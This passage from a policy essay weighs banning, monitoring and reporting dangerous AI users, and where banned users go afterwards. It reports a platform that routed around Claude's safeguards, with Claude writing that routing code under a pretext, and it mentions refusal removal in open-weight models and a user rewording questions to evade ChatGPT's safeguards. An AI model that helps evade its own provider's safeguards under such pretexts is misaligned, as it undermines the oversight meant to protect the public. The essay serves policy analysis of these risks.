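An identity check avoids this problem because even a rich person has only one legal identity. If the provider verified every user's identity document and refused anyone it had banned, a banned user would need somebody else's document to return. Organised groups could probably buy or borrow some, but most individuals would find that much harder than opening an email account. Anthropic has taken a more limited step, strengthening verification for the education, security research and start-up programmes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts.

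Requiring identification would considerably reduce users' privacy. People ask chatbots about illnesses, debts and violent partners, and many would be less frank if the company held a copy of their passport. The sociologist Gary Marx's *What's in a Name?* lists protection, experimentation and the free flow of communication among the main reasons for anonymity. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online support groups for people with AIDS, which couldn't function if members feared that people they knew would find out.

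Ford and Strauss, two computer scientists at MIT, argue that bans fail because people can discard one identity and make another, not because they are anonymous. A service could therefore let people stay anonymous as long as each person gets only one pseudonym. Ford and Strauss propose handing these out at "pseudonym parties", which people attend in person, making it hard to collect two.

Friedman and Resnick had already described a way to limit each person to one username without revealing whose it is. It uses encryption, which they explain with an envelope. A user writes down a new username, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside with her real name. A registrar checks that she hasn't had a username before, signs the envelope without opening it and sends it back. The carbon paper copies the registrar's signature onto the username inside. She can then prove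 that her username is valid, but the registrar doesn't know which username is hers. In their model, this restores full cooperation without dues from newcomers or fees that exclude the poor.

Such a system would make a ban hard to escape without telling the AI provider who anyone is, but it would also make it harder to refer dangerous users to the police. A provider that finds someone planning a shooting and knows only a pseudonym can permanently ban them, yet it may not be able to tell the police who they are. Ordinary identity checks make both bans and referrals easier, and people concerned about Tumbler Ridge might find that a persuasive reason to use them.

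Either system needs some proof of who a person is. Hundreds of millions of people have no official identity document, and others, such as refugees or women whose husbands keep their papers, can't get to theirs. If an AI service becomes necessary for school or work, excluding these people, some of whom have done nothing suspicious, would be a serious harm in itself, and any estimate of the net effect should include it.

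### Sharing signals between providers

Each provider sees only what happens on its own service. The three American agencies warn that distillation campaigns spread their activity across several providers so that no single one sees the pattern, and they recommend that model companies, cloud platforms and resellers compare what they see. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, and OpenAI passed information about the July campaign to groups such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the companies that build the most advanced models.

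A closer precedent for dangerous individuals is Lantern, a programme launched in 2023 by the Tech Coalition, an industry group working against online child sexual abuse. Member companies share signals, such as email addresses, usernames or the digital fingerprints of known abuse images, about accounts that have broken their rules against child exploitation. A company that receives a signal is supposed to investigate on its own service and decide under its own rules, rather than copy the other company's ban.

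If providers automatically copied each other's bans, they would spread mistakes. Suppose five providers each wrongly ban one user in 1,000, independently of one another. If each copied the others' bans, someone with accounts at all five would have about a one in 200 chance of losing all of them by mistake. An appeal to one company might not restore the other four accounts.

Lantern may also be easier to run than a similar scheme for violence would be. Abuse images are illegal nearly everywhere, and companies can check whether an image's fingerprint matches a known one. Deciding whether someone is planning an attack means interpreting private conversations, and the person may be writing fiction. Cooperating against distillation protects companies' own products, but they have less to gain from warning a competitor about a stalker and could be sued for it.

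A provider can reduce the harm to innocent people by checking the identity of users who match a banned account instead of banning them immediately. In the invented example above, it could ask the 10,840 people it flagged to verify their identity and let everybody else sign up as usual. The 9,990 innocent people would be inconvenienced for a few minutes, except for those without documents, who would need another way to prove who they are. Most of the 850 banned users would have to use somebody else's documents or give up on that service.

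## Whether banned users move to other models, and what they can do there

A banned user who can't get back into one AI service can use a different model. How much that matters depends on which one he chooses. The alternatives range from a rival chatbot with its own reviewers to a model on his own computer, where nobody else can see what he does with it.

### Where a banned user can go

The table describes typical substitutes, though individual services vary.

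| Substitute | Cost | Skill needed | Capability | Safeguards | Who can see the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rival provider's chatbot | Free, or about $20 a month | None | About the same | Similar but uneven | The rival |
| An open-weight model run by a hosting company | Usually less than a top closed model | Little | Some months behind | The model's own refusals, plus any the host adds | The host, if it looks |
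| An open-weight model at home | A good graphics card, then electricity | Some | Up to a year behind | The model's own refusals, which a user can remove | Nobody |
| A companion app or "uncensored" chatbot | Free or a small subscription | None | Usually weaker | Often few | The operator, if it looks |
| A tool sold to criminals | Varies widely | Little | Varies, and may be a resold mainstream model | Few | The seller, and sometimes the original provider |

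Moving to a large rival is a banned user's easiest option and probably the least worrying, since the rival has classifiers and reviewers too. But the rival doesn't have the user's history, so it wouldn't know if another company had banned him for planning a shooting. The rival may also be passing his messages to another company's model. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that Anthropic alleges Moonshot and DeepSeek routed live customer conversations through Claude and trained their own models on its answers. If so, someone banned from Claude could have moved to Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi, and kept using Claude without knowing it. Anthropic would have seen the conversation without being able to tell whose it was.

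Hosting companies run open-weight models on their own machines and charge for their use, but the price is rarely an obstacle. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a long simulated attack on a company network. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one full-length attempt cost about $85 with either of two Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Hosts can monitor customers and close their accounts.

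The biggest open-weight models are too big to run at home. Moonshot's Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Smaller models can run at home, and they are improving quickly. *Open-weight models*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

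A model run on a home computer needs no account, so no company can ban its user or notice that the user is getting worse. *Guardrails Under Test*, a 2026 article published by West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, argues that a powerful open-weight model with its refusals removed would suit terrorists very well, because it would be cheap, simple and hard to detect. That is probably right for a small group with some technical skill, but a lone teenager may not bother to set up a model when a website will do.

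Companion apps let people talk to a character that remembers them and usually supports them. "Uncensored" chatbots are marketed as refusing very little. Neither needs to be very capable to appeal to someone who mainly wants agreement.

Attackers already use a range of AI products. Tech Against Terrorism, whose research the West Point article describes, has recorded more than 30 plots and attacks in which AI gave practical help, involving at least 11 tools.

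### What criminals use

Researchers at the security company Sophos read several criminal forums in late 2023 and found more scepticism than enthusiasm about AI. Some members suspected that chatbots sold for criminal use were scams. Criminals use AI far more now, but those suspicions were reasonable. In February 2026 Google described a hacking toolkit that its sellers advertised as a custom-built AI, although it ran on other companies' products, including Google's Gemini.

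Criminals also run a large trade in stolen access to ordinary models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model, and sell them through brokers. One French-speaking activist ran a month-long hacking campaign against European political parties using only stolen keys. A Russian-speaking criminal broke into one AI vendor, then attacked about thirty more AI companies in roughly four days in a failed attempt to reach an unreleased Claude model.

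Some sellers in this market also cheat their buyers. One group offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, and its software stole their logins for resale. A banned fraudster who tries to buy access again could get a worse model and lose control of his own accounts.

These hackers could have downloaded an open-weight model for free, so they must have thought access to Claude was worth stealing. That suggests the substitutes are noticeably worse, at least for hacking. But stolen keys are also attractive because the victim pays the bill and the activity appears under the victim's name. Anthropic also sees only the people who chose Claude, so its reports leave out hackers who are happy with an open-weight model.

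### Using several models before a ban

Providers' threat reports contain many examples of people using more than one model, but most had nothing to do with a ban. Some people needed a different tool. Claude doesn't make images, so someone in rural Bangladesh who used it to invent political news also had it write descriptions of pictures, probably for another company's image generator. A Chinese defence researcher used Claude to build software for planning attacks on air defences and connected the software to a model on an internal network. In November 2025 Google described malware that Russian military hackers used against Ukraine and that got its instructions from an open-weight Chinese model on a hosting service.

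Other users had a closed model help design systems that don't need it to run. A consultant in Mali had Claude do most of the engineering for a state surveillance system that covers about 25 million SIM cards and runs on local models. Anthropic's ban ended his access to Claude but left the system running. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes banned users who wanted ChatGPT's help with proposals and publicity for surveillance tools but didn't use it to do the surveillance. In cases like these, the timing of the ban matters more than whether the user finds another model, because a ban in the first week might stop the project, while a ban after the software is finished achieves very little.

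Refusing a request can also move the work elsewhere, even when the user isn't banned. In mid-October 2025, the user associated with Chinese law enforcement, whom OpenAI later banned, asked ChatGPT to help plan a smear campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but at the end of the month the user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help.

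The wider operation had hundreds of staff and ran DeepSeek and Qwen, two families of Chinese open-weight models, on its own machines. It could have used either in place of OpenAI's model. The campaign flopped anyway, and none of the videos OpenAI found on one of the campaign's YouTube channels had more than four views. OpenAI would not have learned that the campaign had gone ahead if it had already closed the user's account.

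### Moves that followed a ban

The clearest example of people changing models after a ban involves a platform that secretly gave scientists access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. In May 2026 Anthropic's software blocked a request for help with a grant application. The research aimed to find changes to the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus that would help it spread and escape the immune system. Anthropic doesn't claim that the scientists meant any harm, but such work could make the virus more dangerous.

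Anthropic banned the accounts it could find, but the platform's operator was back within days and the virus research continued. The operator then changed the platform to send biology questions to more permissive models, and added a test that failed if a forbidden question reached Claude. Claude wrote much of the code because the operator presented the job as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

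Even in this case, it's hard to say how much the ban changed, because the platform was already sending a competitor's model the questions that Claude would refuse. Refusals had started the move, and the ban may only have sped it up. The operator also kept using Claude for programming through new accounts. One person can therefore both return to the old service and move to another, which the three-route model at the start doesn't allow for. The harm on each route would then depend on which tasks the person takes there.

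A case from Kenya is more ambiguous. OpenAI noticed that someone it had already dealt with was active again and warned Anthropic, which found a Claude account producing fake grassroots tweets in batches of 50. The user may have turned to Claude after losing access to ChatGPT, or may have been using both all along.

If someone was already using two models, a ban on one didn't cause him to find the other, though it may have made him use the other more. So not every case of multi-model use is evidence that bans fail. The threat reports support the weaker claim that well-organised groups can cope with a ban.

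AI providers can't show how many banned users migrate, because they can't tell a user who has moved to another service from one who has given up. OpenAI calls its own view of these actors a "limited snapshot". The British law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more skilled attackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring.

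### When ordinary users lost access

Two cases show how ordinary people react when they lose access to a chatbot. In the first, OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks from the end of March 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how the service handled personal data. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky used records from GitHub, a site where programmers store code, to compare the output of programmers in Italy and other European countries.

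Their first paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), followed more than 8,000 programmers. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Google searches for tools to bypass internet blocks rose, as did use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. The obvious interpretation is that output recovered once people found ways to regain access.

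In the later version of the study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which had a sample of more than 36,000, less experienced programmers produced more and better work for a short time after the block, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. So the fall of one half isn't a reliable estimate of how much people depended on ChatGPT. The rise in searches for ways around the block is easier to believe, but it mainly shows people trying to return to the same service, and they had few good alternatives in early 2023.

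Dangerous users are in a different position from the Italian programmers. OpenAI was blocking a country, so anyone who appeared to be somewhere else could get in. It had no reason to look for particular Italians or close their new accounts. The programmers were also unusually good with computers, and they needed ChatGPT for work they could discuss openly with colleagues, while a banned stalker can't openly ask colleagues to suggest a replacement.

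The second case is closer to the companion apps in the table. Character.AI, which lets people chat with invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended conversations for users under 18 by 25 November. It had faced lawsuits over harm to teenagers, including one from the mother of a boy who killed himself. Before the cut-off, the company limited teenagers to two hours of chat a day, then lowered the limit. It offered them other features, such as making stories and videos.

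No one seems to have publicly measured where those teenagers went. Probably some moved to other companion apps, some lied about their age and some lost interest. Even with good data, we would learn little about bans on dangerous users, because Character.AI removed a feature from a whole age group, with several weeks' notice, and most of those affected had done nothing wrong. They also lost a particular character they might have been fond of, whereas a fraudster only needs another model that can write scam emails.

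### How far open-weight models trail

What a banned user can do elsewhere depends partly on how good the alternatives are. Researchers usually express the gap between closed and open-weight models in months, by finding when the best closed models first performed as well as today's best open-weight model.

| Estimate | What it measures | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
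| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |

The two figures for hacking come from different tests, so the gap didn't necessarily grow between July and October. AISI found a gap of 6 to 10 months in its own tests of models released during most of 2025, so the gap has probably narrowed since then.

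The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American equivalent of AISI, reached a similar result. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's general abilities as equal to those of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. GLM-5.2 was probably the world's best open-weight model when it came out in June.

A model only a few months behind the best closed models can be much less capable if those models have improved suddenly, as they did in April 2026. The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in the simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In a separate test of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi never took full control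 by exploiting a flaw, while the best models did so for about 20 of them.

But the same model completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts. An attacker with a list of poorly defended companies can fail nine times and move on to the next one. In October, Epoch AI reported that a newer open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, before users received the fixes. Someone banned from the best closed models would be a weaker hacker but could still do harm.

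To measure the models' full abilities, CAISI tested the American ones with some of their safeguards switched off, but ordinary customers don't get those versions. If the version a banned user had been using refuses to help with hacking, he may lose much less by moving to an open-weight model than the gap in these comparisons suggests, and could even gain.

### How readily other models help

In official tests by CAISI, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software without saying they were for a crime. It answered more of the sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than the other Chinese models in the test. The later assessment found that Kimi K3 also attempted hacking tasks despite its safeguards.

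The safety organisation SaferAI got a worse result for GLM-5.2, which refused none of its hacking or biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. The two results for GLM-5.2 probably differ because a model can recognise a stated crime more easily than a dangerous task with no stated purpose. A user who was banned after revealing his purpose might avoid stating it next time.

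For violence, the closest evidence is a trial of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, by Tech Against Terrorism. The group graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests that could help a terrorist, and about a third gave help beyond what an ordinary search would produce. The models refused around 80% of requests about explosives but complied with about two-thirds of requests on topics such as planning and avoiding detection.

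Closed models weren't consistently safer than open ones. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, did best, and MiniMax was close behind. The trial included only four closed models, too few to compare closed and open models in general. Still, it shows that someone who switches to another model at random might get more help or less.

*Guardrails Under Test* treats its figures as minimums because every prompt in the trial was a single question with no follow-up, while real users can keep trying. It also tested two models whose refusals someone had removed, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Anyone with a model's files can make such changes or use a copy that somebody else has changed, and no developer can undo them. An open-weight model's refusals are therefore a weak obstacle to a determined user, although they may still stop someone who downloads the ordinary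 version and tries it once.

### Marginal risk

The harm someone does with a closed service isn't all harm that a ban could prevent, because he could do some of it without that service. Researchers call the difference marginal risk:

marginal risk = harm possible with the closed service − harm possible with the best substitute

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hacker could do 100 units of harm with a closed model and 60 with the best open-weight one. The closed model's marginal risk is the difference, 40 units, and a ban can prevent at most that much if he switches immediately. For a stalker who could do 50 units of harm with one chatbot and 49 with another, the marginal risk is 1 unit.

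A ban can also increase harm. If the closed model refuses most of the hacker's requests, he might do only 30 units of harm with it, and a ban that pushes him to the open-weight model would add 30 more. This is one way that users who move can become more dangerous, as in case B of the earlier table. Strong safeguards can therefore make a ban less useful, because they already block much of the help that the ban would take away. They also make the user more likely to leave without being banned.

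For some tasks, the best substitute for a banned user's AI model is a search engine, a book or a friend. Tech Against Terrorism tried to account for this by having software run equivalent web searches and comparing the results with the models' answers. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went beyond what was publicly available. Banned users therefore can't always find the same information by searching, but they may still be able to get it from several other models.

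People also don't always choose the best substitute. In May 2026 Anthropic discovered a researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Safeguards on Anthropic's stronger models had confined this work to Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, among its weakest. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with these two models over several weeks, but Anthropic estimates that they provided mostly clerical help.

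Better open-weight models were available at the time. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, Haiku 4.5 scores about 143, while Kimi K2.6, which came out in April 2026, scores about 152. The index doesn't measure skill in biology, and the researcher may also have used Kimi without Anthropic knowing. But some people seem to stick with a model they know even when a better one is free. If so, a calculation that assumes banned users switch to the best substitute would underestimate what a ban can achieve.

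### Who needs the newest model

A gap of some months between the best closed and open models matters most for work at the limit of what AI can do. A hacker looking for unknown flaws in a browser gets much more from the best closed model than from the best open one, if he can get past its safeguards. If he loses access for six months, defenders also have time to find and fix the same flaws. Similarly, in advanced biology, a weaker model may tidy up a grant application but not solve the problem holding up an experiment.

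The benefit is temporary. If open-weight models stay six months behind the best closed models, a hacker banned in December can expect an open-weight model to match the one he lost by June. The closed models will have improved by then, but he may not need the improvements. A state programme that plans years ahead can wait, or do its less demanding work on open-weight models in the meantime. Waiting is much harder for a criminal who needs money this month.

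Ordinary fraudsters can use less capable models. A romance scammer wants fluent messages in the victim's language and can get them from almost any recent model. A ban still delays him, and it delays a large crew more if the crew has built its software around one provider.

Stalkers can use even less capable models. Doe's ex-boyfriend used GPT-4o to produce official-looking reports about her. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores about 129 on Epoch AI's index, far below the open-weight Kimi K2.6. He could therefore easily find an open-weight model that can write such reports, and a four-month gap wouldn't help Doe.

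The same is true of someone whose violent fixation grows with encouragement. Tech Against Terrorism argues that small pushes over a long conversation can add up, and that critics miss this when they look for one answer that turns a harmless person into a dangerous one. A chatbot can weaken the person's doubts, improve their justification or treat their plan as serious. None of that requires expert knowledge, and a companion app may do it better than a stronger model that argues back.

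For this person, how the substitute model responds to him matters more than how capable it is, so a ban could backfire if he finds one that flatters him. A ban could also make little difference. If OpenAI's account of the Tumbler Ridge shooter is right, ChatGPT was already refusing her requests so often that a second ban would have taken away very little that she wanted.

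## Keeping a dangerous user in view, and telling police, family or services

Banning a dangerous user stops the provider from seeing what he does next, even if the ban takes little help away from him. The provider's reviewers won't find out whether he picks a date, buys a gun or calms down, and they can no longer point him to a helpline or send the police new information.

A Florida case shows that a few more hours of messages can reveal more about a threat. At 5:10 on a Saturday morning in the autumn of 2026, a 30-year-old woman told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office. About 20 hours later, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026), she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic reported her, and deputies arrested her at home. If the company had closed her account after the first message, the deputies would have gone to her door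 without knowing about the gun. It isn't public whether Anthropic left the account open on purpose or hadn't yet read the first message.

### Four responses to the same warning

A provider that takes a flag seriously has roughly four options.

| Response | Help the user still gets | What the provider sees next | Who else knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban alone | None on this account | Nothing, unless it spots a new account | Nobody |
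| Ban with referral | None on this account | Nothing, unless it spots a new account | Police, family or a service |
| Monitoring with restricted help | Ordinary help, but no dangerous help | Whatever the user types | Nobody, unless things get worse |
| Monitoring while police decide | Ordinary help, but no dangerous help | Whatever the user types | Police, who get updates |

OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's first account without referring the case to the police. A referral would have given them information about the user at that point. Such information may be enough if it includes a name and an address, because the police can then visit the person, check for weapons and talk to relatives. But it goes out of date, and after a ban the police can't ask the provider what the person has written since.

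Under monitoring with restricted help, the model refuses any request related to the suspected plan, and a reviewer reads the account regularly. If ChatGPT refused the shooter as often as OpenAI says, its help was restricted, but no reviewer was regularly reading her account.

In the fourth option, the provider calls the police first and keeps the account open for a fixed period, perhaps three days, while the police decide what they want. This seems the best choice when there is a specific threat and a police force that answers quickly. It limits how long the provider serves the suspect, and the police hear about any change in the suspect's plans. It is much less useful if the police take three weeks to reply.

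### The case against monitoring

A provider that monitors a suspect goes on serving someone it believes may kill. Restrictions reduce the help he gets but can't be relied on to stop all of it. If encouragement feeds his violent ideas, ordinary friendly conversation may be the dangerous part. People who think it is wrong to knowingly assist an attacker won't accept the excuse that a reviewer was reading the conversations.

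A jury probably wouldn't either. In a negligence case, the plaintiffs have to show what the company knew, and a monitored account would give them a dated record of employees reading the killer's messages. A provider's lawyers will therefore usually prefer a quick ban, whether or not it makes the intended victim safer.

Monitoring also seriously intrudes on people who have done nothing wrong, such as a novelist whose fiction was flagged. A reviewer who follows an account for a month may read about the user's marriage, health and money, while one who checks a single flagged passage sees only a few paragraphs. Providers could reduce the intrusion, but not eliminate it, by requiring a second person's approval, setting an end date and hiding unrelated conversations from the reviewer.

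Monitoring may not last long either. If a chatbot suddenly starts refusing requests, the user will notice and may leave, as OpenAI says the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. Monitoring also requires someone to be on duty. On a Friday afternoon in August 2026, a Claude user wrote that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive as his target. Brinsa reports that Anthropic called the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday.

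### When to call the police

OpenAI used to report users only when it saw signs of credible and imminent planning. O'Leary wrote that the company had since revised its criteria with mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before OpenAI will report them. This change is sensible, because someone who has discussed all three has nearly finished planning.

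However, OpenAI's April 2026 policy still requires an "imminent and credible risk" for a referral. If the company would now refer the Tumbler Ridge shooter, who attacked eight months after her ban, its reviewers must be interpreting "imminent" quite loosely.

A threshold is a judgement about which mistakes are worse. Let *p* be the chance that a user will attack, *V* the harm an attack would do, *q* the chance that a referral prevents it, and *C* the harm of reporting someone harmless. A referral is worthwhile if

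*p* × *q* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken referral and the police would prevent one attack in ten, the provider should report anyone with more than about a 1% chance of attacking, even though around 99 of every 100 people just above that threshold are harmless. Someone who weighs a mistaken referral ten times as heavily would set the threshold at about 9%.

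### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) lists what the company left out, including which countries received the referrals, how many led to arrests, how many involved threats to a specific person, and how the total compares with earlier quarters. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether the number of referrals is too high or too low.

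It does seem to be a lot compared with the 28 emergency requests for user data that governments sent OpenAI in the first half of 2026, according to the company's *Trust & transparency* page.

OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and links to news reports about two cases. In the first, a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil told ChatGPT over nearly two months that he wanted to kill people, including his eight-year-old son. He wrote that he had offered someone 50,000 to kill them both. According to Teletica's *Le dijo a ChatGPT que quería matar a hijo y fue arrestado* (2026), a republished BBC report, investigators say he also researched ricin, a poison, and reworded his questions to get around ChatGPT's safeguards.

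OpenAI told the FBI, which told the Brazilian authorities. State police arrested him on 19 June, three days after the case reached them, because they believed he planned to kill the boy before the 20th. They found four bottles of unidentified substances and a knotted rope. When the BBC reported on the case in September, investigators were still waiting for forensic results and trying to find out whether he had ever contacted a hitman, so the head of the state's cybercrime police went too far in saying that everything the platform had provided was corroborated.

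The man was released by mid-August, after 54 days in custody, because the investigation had fallen behind. A month later prosecutors still hadn't charged him. He wears an electronic tag and may not contact his son or the boy's mother. His lawyer says he was talking nonsense to a chatbot and took no step towards a crime. Brazilian law normally punishes a plan only once someone starts to carry it out.

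OpenAI also sent the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. Rijo attributes this complaint to the defence, but the police confirm the omission in InternetUA's *Бразильця заарештували після того, як він розповів ChatGPT, що хоче вбити сина* (2026), a fuller version of the BBC report. Maíra Fernandes, a Brazilian criminal lawyer, told the BBC that the whole conversation is needed to see whether the chatbot was reacting to the man or leading him. OpenAI didn't explain the omission. Families are suing the company over what ChatGPT said to violent users, so it shouldn't decide whether investigators need ChatGPT's replies.

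Nobody can know whether the farmer would have killed his son. But the restrictions on him protect the boy in a way that closing a ChatGPT account could not.

The second case is from Florida, and appears to be the one in Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. In March a 25-year-old man told ChatGPT he would kill his ex-girlfriend by the end of the month, and his plan included places she often went. He received eight years' probation and two years of electronic monitoring. This is the best public example of a useful referral, since there was an identifiable victim and a court agreed that the conduct was criminal. It is unclear when OpenAI reported him to the FBI. InternetUA gives the date as August, which would be months after his deadline, but it may have confused the date of the report with that of the news coverage.

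### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic made at least two referrals in 2026, the San Francisco and Florida cases already described. The San Francisco man told a local newspaper that he had been joking, and police had not arrested him as of early September. The Florida woman faces a charge of making a written threat of violence, a second-degree felony. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that the sheriff said the woman had been using Claude like a diary.

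Both explanations could be true, but a guilty person might also give them. Anthropic had good reason to take threats seriously. Days after the August messages, security guards in its lobby stopped a man who said an executive would be killed.

Brinsa doesn't think Anthropic should have kept quiet in either case. He objects that its policies explain what the company may do but not who decides, how quickly or by what standard. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals for the second half of 2025, but doesn't count referrals. Anthropic could reverse those 1,700 bans, which it can't do with a call to the police.

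Anthropic's privacy policy has allowed such calls since July on a "good faith belief", without a court order, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Anthropic Consumer Privacy Policy Takes Effect July 8*. The policy covers individual subscribers and free users, but different terms apply to people who use Claude through an employer or another company's app.

### A thousand false alarms for every attacker

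Attackers are presumably far rarer than returning banned users, so even an excellent detector will mostly flag people who aren't planning an attack. Suppose a service has 1.2 billion users, of whom 120 are planning an attack. If its detector catches all 120 and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 of the rest, it would raise about 120,000 false alarms, or 1,000 for every attacker.

Human reviewers can then remove most of the false alarms. At ten minutes each, reading every alarm would take 20,000 hours, or a year's work for about ten full-time employees, which a large provider can easily afford. Judging the alarms correctly is harder. The last row of the table assumes that reviewers dismiss 99% of the false alarms, but also 10% of the real ones.

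| Stage | Attackers | Harmless users | Share who are attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 120 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| After the detector | 120 | 120,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| After human review | 108 | 1,200 | About 1 in 12 |

If the provider reported everyone the reviewers had not dismissed, the police would visit about 11 harmless people for each attacker, which would be well worth it by the 1% threshold above. But the reviewers would also have dismissed 12 attackers. If one of those attackers later killed someone, a court might see that an employee had read the person's messages and dismissed the case.

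All these rates are invented. Real cases are also less clear-cut, because some people who aren't planning a massacre are stalking someone or thinking about suicide. A false alarm about a massacre may therefore still point to a real problem, though the police may be the wrong people to call about it.

### What the law requires

The clearest duty to report in both the United States and Canada concerns child sexual abuse. American law requires online providers to report child sexual abuse material to a national clearinghouse if they find it, but doesn't require them to look for it. OpenAI sent 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026, roughly 300 times its later rate of police referrals. Canada has had a similar reporting law since 2011.

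The law mostly permits companies to report threats of violence rather than requiring them to. US federal law lets communications companies give the authorities a user's messages if they believe in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury, though how far that law covers chatbots is debatable. Canadian privacy law has a comparable exception for emergencies. One question in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits is whether an AI company also has a duty to warn under ordinary negligence law.

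New chatbot laws have focused on self-harm. California's law on companion chatbots, signed in October 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, but doesn't require them to report threats against other people. The Online Harms Act that Canada's government proposed in 2024 dealt with social media and lapsed in January 2025.

Experience with child abuse reports suggests that Owen and Hayes are right to be wary of compulsory reporting. In 2024 Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues at Stanford found that the volume of reports overwhelmed American police, who struggled to tell which were urgent. Threats would be harder to sort than images. If the law punished providers for missing an attacker but not for reporting a harmless user, they would report many harmless users, such as novelists.

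A duty to search could also weaken prosecutions in American courts. When a company searches its own service voluntarily, the constitutional limits on police searches generally don't apply. If the government ordered the search, a defendant could argue that the company was acting for the police and needed a warrant, and a judge might exclude the evidence.

### Parents and trusted contacts

A provider can also tell someone who knows the user. OpenAI lets parents link their accounts to a teenager's. Parents can't read the conversations, but OpenAI may notify them if its software and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. Since July 2026, it has also alerted parents if it closes the teenager's account over violence, and it is working on alerts for paused accounts (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks*).

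Alerting a parent is probably the most promising kind of referral for teenagers. A parent can look in a bedroom, lock up a gun or call a doctor the same evening, and a mistaken alert leads to an awkward conversation rather than a police raid. But it works only if the parent's and teenager's accounts are linked, and the parent may be the intended victim or the person with the gun.

The alerts may also be unreliable. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October 2026, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account, and no alerts arrived. Human reviewers might have doubted the accounts because they were new, and the tests weren't about violence. Still, a parent who trusts the system may assume that no alert means nothing is wrong.

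OpenAI announced in April that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, whom it could notify when the user seemed to need support. This might help someone who is frightened by their own thoughts, but it would do little about someone who doesn't want to be stopped, since they can choose not to name a contact.

### Whether referral prevents violence

The public cases can't show whether these measures prevent attacks. None of the people in them is known to have attacked anyone afterwards, but perhaps none would have anyway. Research on threat assessment is a little more informative.

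James and Farnham (2016) studied 100 people handled by Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, where police and mental health staff deal with people who harass politicians or the royal family. In the year after the centre stepped in, these people sent fewer disturbing messages, made fewer worrying approaches and had less contact with the police than in the year before. But the study had no comparison group, and people tend to come to the centre's attention at their worst, so some would have calmed down regardless.

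A randomised trial in American schools offers a closer parallel to the choice between banning a user and referring them. Cornell, Allen and Fan (2012) randomly assigned 40 schools either to train a threat assessment team or to wait. Among 201 students who had made threats, those in schools with trained teams were much more likely to receive counselling and much less likely to get a long suspension. So schools can respond to threats with help instead of exclusion. The trial was far too small to show whether this prevented serious violence, which was rare in both groups.

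These specialists could meet the person and talk to people who knew him, whereas a referral from an AI company may begin with only text and an email address.

### Whether it drives people away

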